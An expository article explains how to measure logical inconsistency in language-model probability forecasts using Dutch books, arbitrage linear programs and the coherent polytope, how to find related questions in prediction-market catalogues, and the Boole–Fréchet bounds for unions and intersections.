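# Detecting logically inconsistent probability judgments across large sets of questions put to AI models

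## What makes a set of probability judgments contradictory

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will give a probability for almost any event, and people use these forecasts when they think about elections, storms or markets. Software can ask a model thousands of related questions, but the model usually answers each one separately, so its answers can conflict. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance of rain or snow. We can tell today that at least one answer is wrong, because rain or snow can't be less likely than rain. Detecting logically inconsistent probability judgments means searching for such conflicts. Some involve only two questions and are easy to spot. Others appear only when someone compares many answers at once, and finding those takes some mathematics.

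Most of that mathematics predates language models by decades. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" touched on the central idea. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s, using bets to define what it means for probabilities to be consistent with one another.

### Two parties with a 60% chance each

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecasting system that puts both the Democratic and the Republican party at 60% to win the 2024 US presidential election. At most one of them can win, so the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 100%, and the size of this contradiction can be measured using bets.

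Each stated probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays a stake of 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone can buy or sell tickets, or fractions of tickets, at that price. If a bettor sells half a ticket on each party, the two sales bring in 0.30 each, and the bettor owes 0.50 if either party wins.

| Winner | Received | Paid out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
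| Republicans | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Someone else | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The two stakes sum to 1, so the bettor is sure of at least 0.10 per unit of total stake, and no other split guarantees more. Selling 0.6 of a ticket on the Democrats and 0.4 on the Republicans also brings in 0.60, but the bettor must pay out all of it if the Democrats win.

A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) computed such profits for fifteen models, although nobody trades with the models in practice. They treat the profits as a measure of how inconsistent the forecasts are with one another, not as financial returns.

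The question set is the set of yes-or-no questions, each about one event, for which a model gives probabilities. An atom is a logically possible combination of answers to all the questions. The election example has two questions and three atoms: the Democrats win, the Republicans win, or neither does. The fourth combination, in which both win, is impossible. The stated probabilities are coherent if there is a way to divide a total probability of 1 among the atoms that gives every event exactly its stated probability, and incoherent otherwise.

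By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. To see why coherence rules out a Dutch book, suppose some distribution over the atoms reproduces all the stated probabilities. Under that distribution, each ticket's price equals its expected payout, so every bet has an average profit of zero, and so does any combination of bets. The profit therefore cannot be positive in every atom, as a Dutch book requires. Kemeny and Lehman proved this direction independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The other direction, that a Dutch book exists against every incoherent set, follows from the calculation in the next two parts of this section.

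The "if and only if" matters for auditing a model because, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out, a set of answers that passes this test cannot fail any further test of coherence on the same answers. Answers that satisfy a list of separate rules, such as that an event and its negation sum to 1 or that a part is never likelier than the whole, may still be incoherent.

### The largest guaranteed profit

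*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example of a contradictory set of judgments in which no two conflict. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people who carry at least two of three particular genes. Among patients with the disease, 60% carry each gene. Any two of these figures are compatible with the doctor's hypothesis, but all three together are not. If every patient carried at least two of the genes, the average per patient would be at least two, but three frequencies of 60% give an average of only 1.8.

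If the auditor treats the hypothesis as settled, four atoms remain. The table has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the event happens in that atom.

| | Genes 1 and 2 only | Genes 1 and 3 only | Genes 2 and 3 only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gene 2 present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gene 3 present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is the incidence matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it does not. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and bᵢ for the stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. A bet costs bᵢpᵢ and returns bᵢMᵢⱼ, so in atom j all the bets together earn

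Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor cannot know which atom will come true and so counts only the worst one. The arbitrage profit, as Andrews and Sarkar define it, is the best worst case that any choice of stakes can secure:

maximise over b the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

In the gene example, the best bettor buys a third of a ticket on each gene. This costs 0.60 and pays at least 2/3, which guarantees a profit of 1/15, or about 0.067.

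Without the cap on total stake, the problem would have no finite answer, because doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) leaves the stakes uncapped, so it treats a Dutch book only as a yes-or-no diagnostic. With the cap, the size of the profit measures how contradictory the judgments are. A graded measure suits language models better than a yes-or-no test, since their answers vary a little from run to run. Paleka and colleagues remark that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

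The problem is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The variable t represents the guaranteed profit, and the program maximises t subject to one inequality for each atom, requiring the bets to earn at least t there. Splitting each stake into two non-negative amounts, one for the event and one against it, removes the absolute values. Standard software solves such programs and returns the winning bets along with the profit, so the auditor learns which answers clash.

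### Profit as distance

The arbitrage profit also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. It equals the size of the smallest change to the forecasts that would make them coherent, where the size of a change is the largest amount that any single forecast moves. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this in a few lines and credits the result to earlier work. Andrews and Sarkar take the same approach, which is as follows.

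Fix the stakes b. The bets earn some amount in each atom, and the bettor counts the smallest. Now let π be any distribution over the atoms, with weight πⱼ on atom j. The average earnings under π can never fall below the smallest value, and they equal it when π puts all its weight on the worst atom. So the auditor may replace "the worst atom" by "the worst distribution" without changing anything. Under π, event i has probability (Mπ)ᵢ, the sum of the weights of the atoms in which it happens. The arbitrage profit is therefore

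max over b, min over π, of Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).

This describes a game in which a bettor chooses b first and an opponent who has seen b replies with π. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, present de Finetti's argument in the same way, as a game between a bookmaker and a gambler in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Moving second is in general an advantage. The minimax theorem removes that advantage when the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex (a set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members). All of these conditions hold here, so the order of play can change:

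min over π, max over b, of Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).

Now the bettor moves second and knows π. The best reply is simple. Find the event for which (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ differ most, put the whole unit of stake on it, and bet in the direction of the difference. The reply earns exactly that largest difference, which leaves

min over π of maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

Every distribution π gives a coherent set of forecasts Mπ, and every coherent set arises this way, so the last expression is the distance from the stated forecasts p to the nearest coherent ones. This distance is zero exactly when some π reproduces p. If the forecasts are incoherent, the distance is therefore positive and a bettor can guarantee a profit of the same size, which proves the missing half of de Finetti's theorem.

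This holds in both examples. Lowering each party's probability from 60% to 50% restores coherence with a change of 0.10. Raising each gene's probability from 60% to two thirds restores it with a change of one fifteenth, and the matching π gives each of the three two-gene atoms a probability of one third.

If a model's probabilities are coherent before being rounded to four decimal places, rounding changes each forecast by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone cannot create an arbitrage profit larger than that. For answers in whole percentages, the limit is 0.005.

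Using this distance also avoids having to settle an old dispute among philosophers about what a Dutch book proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objections: a person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could even win, since reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns a sure loss into a sure gain. These objections are serious problems for the claim that incoherent beliefs are irrational because they cost money, but they don't apply to the claim that a set of forecasts lies 0.10 from the nearest set a probability distribution could produce.

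The cap on total stake is a choice, though, and other choices give different numbers. Schervish and colleagues divide the sure gain by the amount one side must put up to cover its possible losses. For the two parties at 60%, that gives 1/6 if the divisor is the bookmaker's contribution and 1/4 if it is the gambler's. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, caps each stake separately, which gives a (weighted) sum of the changes across all forecasts instead of the largest change. The difference shows up in large question sets. Suppose a model makes the 60–60 mistake in two unrelated elections. The largest change needed is still 0.10, but the unweighted sum of changes doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. A low arbitrage profit therefore means that no forecast has to move far, but it does not show how many have to move. Adding questions can raise the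 arbitrage profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ones.

### The coherent polytope

Geometry gives a picture of the same facts. List the stated probabilities as the coordinates of a point, one coordinate per question. Each atom is also a point, with coordinates 0 and 1, namely its column in M. Any distribution over the atoms produces a weighted average of these points. The set of all such averages is the coherent polytope:

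C = {Mπ : πⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, Σⱼ πⱼ = 1}.

C is the convex hull of the columns of M, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For the two parties, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The point (0.6, 0.6) lies just beyond the slanted side, where the two probabilities sum to 1. It violates the inequality that the probabilities sum to at most 1, which corresponds to the bettor's equal stakes against both parties. Every Dutch book yields an inequality that all coherent forecasts satisfy and the stated forecasts violate.

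Researchers who design prediction markets use the same object. In *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) note that a market offers no risk-free profit exactly when its prices lie within the convex hull of its securities' payoffs.

Logical relations, the facts that rule out some combinations of answers, determine the polytope's shape. If the events are unrelated, every pattern of yes and no is an atom, C is the whole cube of possible answers, and every set of forecasts is coherent, even a strange one. Any probability is also coherent for a single question about an event that is neither certain nor impossible. Each relation removes corners from the cube and shrinks the set of coherent forecasts.

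The result therefore depends heavily on which relations the auditor includes. Kato notes that leaving out a true relation enlarges the polytope and can only hide contradictions, whereas including an incorrect one can make consistent forecasts look contradictory. The gene example shows a milder version of this problem. Finger treats the doctor's hypothesis as three further statements ("gene 1 or gene 2 is present", and so on), each with a stated probability of 1, rather than as settled. Those probabilities can then be adjusted too, which lowers the arbitrage profit from one fifteenth to one thirtieth.

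### Outcomes, sessions and accuracy

The linear program needs only the stated probabilities and the matrix M, because the minimum over atoms stands in for the unknown outcome. An auditor can therefore run it on the day the model answers. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to stock returns on single trading days up to ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues built a collection of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The usual test, comparing forecasts with outcomes, comes too late to be useful for forecasts this distant.

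How the auditor asks the questions matters, because a model that sees all the related questions in one list can adjust its numbers until they are consistent, which is a different and easier task. In both studies the model received each question separately, and Andrews and Sarkar gave each question its own session with no access to the other questions or answers. They did this because different users ask different questions and share no context. Software often asks questions separately too. Kato describes a customer-service program that sends a message to the billing department if the probability that it is a refund request is high enough, and to first-line support if the probability that it is some other request is high enough. If the two probabilities are inconsistent, the message may go to both places or to neither.

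When a model answers questions in separate sessions, it is unclear whether the answers belong to one forecaster. Andrews recommends fixing a role for the model, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role, because answers given in different roles may not need to agree. Dragonevskiy's standard is stricter in another respect, since it requires the model to give the same claim the same probability in every wording, format or language that the person deploying it has declared equivalent. The test applies to the model's answers, and Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether those answers correspond to anything one could call the model's beliefs.

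Coherent forecasts can be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, because assigning all the probability to one outcome is still a valid probability distribution. Forecasts can also be incoherent even when they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In an example of Kato's, a forecaster always correctly answers 0 or 1 when asked whether an event will happen, but always answers 0.5 when asked whether it will not happen. If the event occurs in half of all cases, both series of answers are calibrated, but the two answers in each case sum to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

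A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. When a model gives both parties a 60% chance, the Democrats' figure may be accurate and the Republicans' too high, or the reverse, or both may be far off. Kato proves more generally that, without further assumptions, the other answers in a set can never show that a particular answer is wrong.

If forecasts are incoherent, better ones were available. Accuracy is usually measured here by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. Moving both parties from 60% to 50% improves the score from 0.26 to 0.25 if either party wins and from 0.36 to 0.25 if neither does. Dragonevskiy extends a known result to show that such an improvement always exists. Replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, here measured by straight-line distance, lowers the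 Brier score in every atom. De Finetti had also used squared error to define coherence, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that this gives the same concept as the definition based on bets. The improvement can be tiny, and the new forecasts may still be poor.

### How the number of atoms grows

M can be written out by hand for two parties or three genes, but larger question sets can require too many columns. A set of n unrelated yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, or atoms, each with its own column. Ten events give 1,024 atoms, and twenty give more than a million.

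Dudík and colleagues take a US presidential election as their running example and treat it as 51 separate two-party contests, one for each state and the District of Columbia. That makes 2⁵¹ atoms, or about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. If the question set contained only the 51 contests, the number of atoms would not matter, since unrelated events cannot produce a contradiction. But a forecaster will also face questions such as whether the same party wins both Ohio and Florida, or whether the Republicans win nationally. The results of the contests determine the answers, so these questions add rows to M but no columns. They also make contradictions possible, and the linear program then has an inequality for each atom.

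The number of atoms depends more on how freely the events can combine than on how many questions there are. Fifty-one candidates for a single office give just 52 atoms, one for each candidate winning and one for somebody else winning. For the 51 state contests, a matrix with one column per atom would need about 14 petabytes for the contests' rows alone, at one bit per entry, and each additional independent contest would double the number of columns.

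## Finding which questions are logically related

The linear program for the arbitrage profit uses the matrix M, and writing down M requires knowing which combinations of answers are possible. These are easy to list for two parties competing for one presidency, but for thousands of questions, someone first has to work out how the questions are logically related.

An auditor can write new questions with known logical relations or search an existing catalogue for related questions. Writing new questions gives more reliable relations, but it tests the model on questions that nobody outside the audit has asked. Searching a catalogue finds questions that people care about, but it leads to many more mistakes about how the questions are related.

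### Writing questions with known relations

Paleka and colleagues began with base questions. They took some from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the rest from news articles and lists of topics. Each question has a short title, a body that defines what counts as a yes, and a date by which the answer is due. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then screened out questions that were vague or whose title and body did not match. Of more than 500 questions from the two websites, 242 passed.

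GPT-4o then built small groups of questions around the base questions. From a single question P it wrote the negation, "not P". From two questions P and Q it wrote "P and Q", "P or Q" and the conditional question "given P, will Q happen?". For example, one base question is whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and another is whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028. The "P and Q" question is whether both will happen, so its probability can't exceed that of either event.

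The questions "not P", "P and Q" and "P or Q" add rows to M but no atoms, like the combined questions about the state contests. But the conditional question "given P, will Q happen?" has no answer if P doesn't happen, and Paleka and colleagues treat a bet on it as void in that case. The probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of P and Q. This rule multiplies two forecasts, so it isn't one of the linear inequalities that define the coherent polytope.

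Many pairs of base questions make odd combinations. Someone might want to know the chance that Donald Trump wins an election and the economy then grows quickly, but few people would ask for the chance that Trump wins and someone sets a new deadlift record. For each type of check that combines base questions, the model therefore scored 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept the top 200 so that the questions would be close to ones people might ask. The scores don't affect the logic, because "P and Q" implies P however strange the pair is.

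A second model call then checked that each group had the intended relation. Getting the relation right is hardest for implications, where the model has to find a consequence of P instead of combining given parts. The checker's instructions include a plausible but invalid implication, that if half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, Asia must have at least 3 billion people. That would follow if the world still had 8 billion people, but nobody knows the population in 2050, so the checker should reject the pair. It should accept a pair in which an epidemic means more than 15 infections per 100,000 people in one question and more than 10 in the other.

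Wording is the main source of error here. Paleka and colleagues report that only the newest models of the time could write a body for a combined question that matched the questions being combined. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the combined questions, so it could easily overlook its own mistakes. The error rate they report, under 5%, is for the recorded outcomes of past questions, not the logical relations.

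One of their sample questions asks in its title whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its body accepts a landing up to 31 December 2030. If the negation followed the title and asked whether SpaceX would fail to land anyone before 2030, a landing in June 2030 would make both answers yes. The two probabilities could then coherently sum to more than 1, and the audit would report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

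### Building questions from a number

Wording matters much less if every question is about the same number, as with Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Two sets of questions asked how many named storms there would be in 2024, but they divided the range differently. One used fewer than 16, 16–20, 21–25 and more than 25. The other used fewer than 11, 11–14 and more than 14.

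Cutting the range wherever either set has a boundary gives six bins, which are the atoms. Each question covers one or more of them.

| Number of storms | 0–10 | 11–14 | 15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16–20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| More than 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fewer than 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
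| 11–14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A short program can fill in this table without a language model, and every relation among the questions follows from the table, including those that involve several at once. For instance, the probabilities of 16–20, 21–25 and more than 25 storms can't sum to more than the probability of more than 14, and the difference is the probability of 15 storms. These seven questions have six atoms, whereas seven unrelated questions would have 128.

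The relations are exact only if all the questions use the same count from the same source over the same period, and the bins don't overlap. Saguillo and colleagues found a Polymarket market on the winning margin in Iowa where a margin of exactly 4% fell into two bins. The method also works only for numbers, and it can't relate a storm count to an election, or even one stock to another.

### The number of pairs

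In an existing catalogue of questions, the auditor has to look for the logical relations between them. A set of n questions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 questions give 49,995,000, and doubling the number of questions roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check.

Some inconsistencies appear only among three or more questions. Suppose a model gives the Republicans a 10% chance of winning the House, a 10% chance of winning the Senate and a 60% chance of winning at least one of the two. No two of these forecasts conflict, but the chance of winning at least one chamber can't exceed the sum of the other two, 20%. To find that relation, a program has to consider all three questions together, and 10,000 questions contain about 167 billion groups of three.

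Researchers therefore filter the pairs before a language model reads them. Many filters use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The table shows what some simple filters would do to a catalogue of 10,000 questions.

| Pairs that the model reads | Number of pairs | Relations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 49,995,000 | None |
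| Pairs within 20 equal topic groups | 2,495,000 | Those between topics |
| Each question with its 20 most similar | At most 200,000 | Those between questions with dissimilar texts |
| Pairs within batches of ten | 45,000 | Those between batches |

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, combined several filters to match more than 100,000 events across ten betting platforms. These events form over 5 billion pairs, so they compared only events from different platforms that shared one of 20 categories and had overlapping dates. This left roughly 10,000 candidates for each event. They then used embeddings to select the 20 most similar candidates and had a language model read those. The whole search used about 200 million tokens, or about 2,000 per event.

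Some relations need no search because the platform declares them. Polymarket now links questions that are alternative outcomes of one event, such as the candidates in an election, so exactly one of them should come true. Its older markets had no such links, so Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, inferred likely groups from the wording and checked them by hand against the rules, which gave 51 groups covering 235 questions. Even declared groups can be wrong. Saguillo and colleagues mention the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won, although Polymarket's rules allowed only one winner.

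### Related election questions on Polymarket

Saguillo and colleagues looked for undeclared relations among Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. A market there is either a single yes-or-no question or a linked group of questions, and that year's catalogue held 10,237 markets with 17,218 questions. They used embeddings to sort the markets into seven topics. In a hand check of 100 markets, 92% were in the right topic, although some weather markets had ended up under "Twitter". They compared two markets only if they shared a topic and an end date. Politics markets that closed on 5 November 2024, the day of the US elections, formed a group of 305, which made 46,360 pairs to compare.

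For each pair, the researchers gave a language model all the questions in both markets and asked it to list the atoms, meaning every possible combination of true and false answers. If the list left out combinations that the two markets would allow separately, they labelled the pair dependent. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was a fairly small open model from 2025, and it did poorly on long lists. In a trial on 128 single markets with known correct answers, it got only 101 right. The researchers therefore cut each large market down to its four most heavily traded questions and a fifth covering everything else.

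| Result | Pairs of markets |
|---|---|
| No usable answer from the model | 4,727 |
| Labelled independent | 40,057 |
| Labelled dependent | 1,576 |
| Dependent, and passed an automatic test | 374 |
| Passed the test, and confirmed by hand | 13 |

The automatic test looked for a set of outcomes in one market that comes true exactly when a set in the other does. For example, "A Democrat wins Georgia" comes true exactly when one of the Democratic winning margins in Georgia does. Fewer than 4% of the pairs that passed were confirmed when checked by hand. The published breakdown contains an error, because it lists only four pairs of multi-question markets as passing the automatic test but 11 as confirmed afterwards.

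Most of the false positives had one of two causes. In some pairs, one market's result made the other's more likely without determining it, as with the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency. In others, the model confused different contests, such as the popular vote with the electoral college or the Senate with the House. Ambiguous wording also caused errors. Saguillo and colleagues attribute 1,469 invalid pairs to eight markets, including one on which state would be the "tipping point" and one on which Republican would be the next to drop out of the presidential race.

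False positives are hard to avoid when few pairs are related. Suppose 100 of the 46,360 pairs were related, and a model identified all of them but also flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag about 460 unrelated pairs, more than four for every related one.

The figure of 13 undercounts the logical relations, because Saguillo and colleagues wanted only pairs that allow a particular trade. That trade requires two sets of outcomes that always come true together, so a one-way implication doesn't qualify. They excluded the two storm markets for this reason, although the table above shows several relations that an auditor could use. They also rejected a pair in which one market was on a Democrat winning Montana and the other on Kamala Harris winning a state that Trump had carried in 2020. The first event all but implies the second, but the researchers objected that the Democratic candidate might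 not have been Harris. They found 28 pairs with a similar pattern.

At least one of the 13 is doubtful too. It links who wins New York to whether New York would "move right". A Republican victory there would be a move to the right, but a narrower Democratic victory than in 2020 would also be one, so the two events are not equivalent.

Saguillo and colleagues report no audit of the 40,057 pairs labelled independent, so nobody knows how many relations the search missed. If only 1% of those labels were wrong, the model missed about 400 relations, some thirty times the number confirmed. If a person checked 300 of these pairs at random and found no relations, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would still be about 1%. To show that the model had missed no more than 13 relations, the person would have to read about 9,000 pairs without finding any relations.

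The requirement of a shared end date removed other relations before they reached the model, including one of the simplest and most useful implications in forecasting. An event that happens by June has also happened by December, so the June question can't have the higher probability.

### Pairs whose prices move together

In *Semantic Trading*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) look for a looser kind of relation. They group questions by topic and ask a language model for pairs that will probably have the same answer or opposite answers. On Polymarket questions from April to July 2025, between 51% and 73% of the model's predictions were correct, depending on the month.

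Many of these pairs have no logical relation. For instance, the model predicted that the questions of whether the US would impose a tariff on European alcohol and whether the EU would impose one on American goods would have the same answer, because the EU would probably retaliate. That may be a good forecast, but either tariff could happen without the other, so any two probabilities for them are coherent.

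The label "opposite" is also a problem, because the model can apply it to questions that are not negations of each other. With 95% confidence, the model gave this label to the questions of whether Trump would increase tariffs on Canada or remove them before May. An auditor who treated one as the negation of the other would expect the two probabilities to sum to 1. From forecasts of 20% and 10%, the auditor would compute an arbitrage profit of 0.35, although those forecasts are sensible if Trump is likely to leave tariffs alone. Both events could even happen, if he raised tariffs in March and removed them in April.

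In a version from October 2026, Capponi and colleagues applied the approach to eight monthly catalogues from Kalshi, an American betting exchange, covering February to September 2026. The model compared questions only within batches of ten. It proposed 5,667 relations, each marked plus if the two prices should move together or minus if they should move in opposite directions. The researchers then tested whether prices in these pairs moved as predicted more often than prices in similar pairs without a proposed relation.

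The effect was small. In one of the more favourable settings, which used price changes over three hours, the average correlation in the predicted direction was 0.045 for the proposed pairs and −0.026 for the comparison pairs. This gap of 0.071 grew to 0.213 for the relations the model had rated strongest. But Capponi and colleagues tried 1,344 combinations of settings, and none of those covering all eight months remained statistically significant after correction for the number of attempts. They describe the comparisons as exploratory.

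Price movements are a poor test of whether questions are logically related. Kalshi asked whether Trump would be impeached and removed, and also whether he would leave office before 20 January 2029. Removal implies departure, but if traders think removal is very unlikely, its price may stay near zero while rumours of a resignation move the other price, and the correlation will be weak. A positive correlation also doesn't show which event implies the other. The auditor needs to know this because departure can be much more likely than removal but never less likely. Correlated pairs are more useful as candidates for a stricter check.

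### Contradictions that disappear when someone reads the rules

Kalshi and Polymarket both take bets on the highest temperature in New York City. Gebele and Matthes point out that Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park while Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, and that the two stations often record different temperatures.

Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that the temperature will exceed 90°F in Central Park on a summer day and a 65% chance that it will at LaGuardia that same day. If both questions were about the same thermometer, the answers would contradict each other, and a bettor could lock in a gain of 0.05 by buying half a ticket on Central Park for 0.275 and selling half a ticket on LaGuardia for 0.325.

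| Above 90°F | Profit |
|---|---|
| At both stations | 0.05 |
| At neither station | 0.05 |
| Only in Central Park | 0.55 |
| Only at LaGuardia | −0.45 |

An auditor who assumes the questions are equivalent includes only the first two rows and reports an arbitrage profit of 0.05. With all four rows, no profit is guaranteed, and the two forecasts are coherent. Gebele and Matthes compared the rules of the markets they had matched and, where they could, the outcomes. This was the only false match they found, and both their software and their human annotator had missed the difference.

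Their other example involves two questions about the 2024 US presidential election with different deadlines. Polymarket settled its main question according to the calls of major news networks, and Kalshi according to who was inaugurated the following January. Gebele and Matthes treat a Trump inauguration as implying that the networks had called the race for Trump, though they concede that a candidate the networks had declared the loser could conceivably take office.

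A relation with such rare exceptions can still be useful. Suppose A implies B except in cases to which the forecaster gives a total probability of ε. Coherent forecasts can then give A a probability at most ε higher than B's, so the false arbitrage profit from this pair is at most ε/2. If ε is 1%, the limit is 0.005, and rounding forecasts to whole percentages can cause a profit at least that large. The auditor can keep the relation and ignore profits that small. This doesn't work for the two weather stations, because they disagree too often.

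In a large audit, small exceptions add up. If the atoms the auditor wrongly excluded have total probability ε, the false profit for the whole question set can be as large as ε. A hundred relations that each fail 1% of the time, in different circumstances, could together produce a serious false alarm.

### How accurately models label relations

Gebele and Matthes (2026) used a model to decide whether two events were equivalent, whether one implied the other, or neither. On 1,000 of the harder cases, its agreement with human judgment was 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They put the false-positive rate below 2%. If that means the share of accepted relations that are wrong, up to about 260 of the 13,130 equivalences and implications they found could be false.

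They also report that 99.9% of verified relations were among the 20 most similar candidates. This is reassuring about the embeddings, but the figure covers only verified relations, so a relation that never reached the verifier would not lower it. Most of the errors they found were missed relations. They instructed the model to ignore contrived edge cases and to assume standard conventions where the rules didn't specify any. That is reasonable for finding similar bets, but it lets the model accept relations that have the rare exceptions discussed above.

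*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a related task: judging whether a sentence in a news story cited the betting market retrieved for it. Two human annotators agreed with 97.6% and 96.2% of the matches the model accepted. Recognising a citation is easier than proving that one event implies another, and the sample included only accepted matches, so these percentages don't measure how many the model missed.

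These results look far better than the 13 confirmed pairs out of 1,576 on Polymarket, but the tasks were different. Saguillo and colleagues used a weaker model, compared all kinds of election markets and accepted only a narrow type of relation. A current model would probably return fewer unusable answers and confuse fewer contests, but it would still have to deal with vague rules.

False alarms are easier to correct than missed relations. A person can check an apparent contradiction by reading the full rules of the questions in the winning bets before reporting it, but a missed relation produces no bets to inspect.

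## Bounds on the probability of unions and intersections

Many of the relations that an auditor can rely on involve "and" or "or". For example, an auditor might ask a model for the probabilities that the Democrats will win Michigan, that they will win Pennsylvania, that they will win both states, and that they will win at least one. The union of a set of events is the event that at least one of them happens, and the intersection is the event that all of them happen. Forecasts for the separate events limit which forecasts for their union and intersection are coherent, and mathematicians since George Boole in the 1850s have expressed these limits as inequalities. Every probability distribution satisfies the inequalities, so an auditor can check a model's stated probabilities against them. Any violation shows that the forecasts are incoherent, but forecasts that satisfy a list of inequalities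 may still be incoherent, because the set of all forecasts that satisfy the list is a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains the coherent polytope.

### Two events

Suppose a model gives event A probability a and event B probability b. If x is the probability that both happen, the four atoms have these probabilities:

| Atom | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both happen | x |
| Only A happens | a − x |
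| Only B happens | b − x |
| Neither happens | 1 − a − b + x |

None of the four can be negative, so x must be at least 0 and at least a + b − 1, and at most a and at most b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The union has probability a + b − x, which is smallest when the overlap x is largest. Putting in the two limits for x gives

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. They are implicit in Boole's work of 1854, and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

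These are the tightest bounds that follow from a and b alone. For any x within its limits, the four entries in the table are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution that gives A and B exactly their stated probabilities. For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, the probability of both can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. It would be 0.42 if A and B were independent, but a forecaster who says 0.3 or 0.6 is also consistent.

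If the model has forecast A, B, their union and their intersection, the four forecasts must satisfy P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B). For example, if P(A) is 0.7 and P(B) is 0.6, forecasts of 0.5 for the intersection and 0.95 for the union are each within their own bounds, but they sum to 1.45 instead of 1.3.

Every violated inequality also lets the auditor construct a Dutch book. The auditor stakes an amount on each forecast equal to the size of its coefficient in the inequality, buying or selling according to the direction of the error. If the inequality fails by g and the sizes of the coefficients sum to c, these bets earn at least g/c per unit staked. The equation above fails by 0.15 and involves four forecasts, each with a coefficient of size 1, so the profit is at least 0.0375 per unit staked.

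### More than two events

For m events with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the same bounds become

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, Σ pᵢ),

max(0, Σ pᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min pᵢ.

The union is at least as probable as the largest pᵢ because each event implies the union, and the intersection is at most as probable as the smallest pᵢ because the intersection implies each event. To get the upper limit on the union, let N be the number of events that happen. The average of N is Σ pᵢ, and N is at least 1 whenever any event happens, so the probability of the union can't exceed Σ pᵢ. This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. By the same inequality, the probability that at least one event fails to happen is at most Σ (1 − pᵢ), so the probability of the intersection is at least 1 − Σ (1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − (m − 1).

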